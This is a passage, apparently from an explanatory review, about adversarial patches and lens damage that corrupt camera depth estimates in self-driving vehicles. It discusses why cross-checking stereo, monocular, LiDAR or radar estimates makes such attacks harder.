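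The stereo texture for whole vehicles and the scratched cover over one lens of a stereo camera, both described earlier, also produced wrong stereo depth, so stereo depth is not a reliable check on a monocular estimate. But to pass a cross-check, an attacker must make both estimates wrong by a similar amount. Xing and colleagues attacked only stereo depth. If their patch left the monocular estimate intact, the two values would disagree, and a program that always used the stereo value would use the wrong one.

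Comparing the estimate with LiDAR or radar would force the attacker to falsify a different kind of measurement, such as the return time of a laser pulse. There is no obvious way to do this with a printed color pattern. Cheng and colleagues excluded these sensors because they studied systems that rely on cameras alone.
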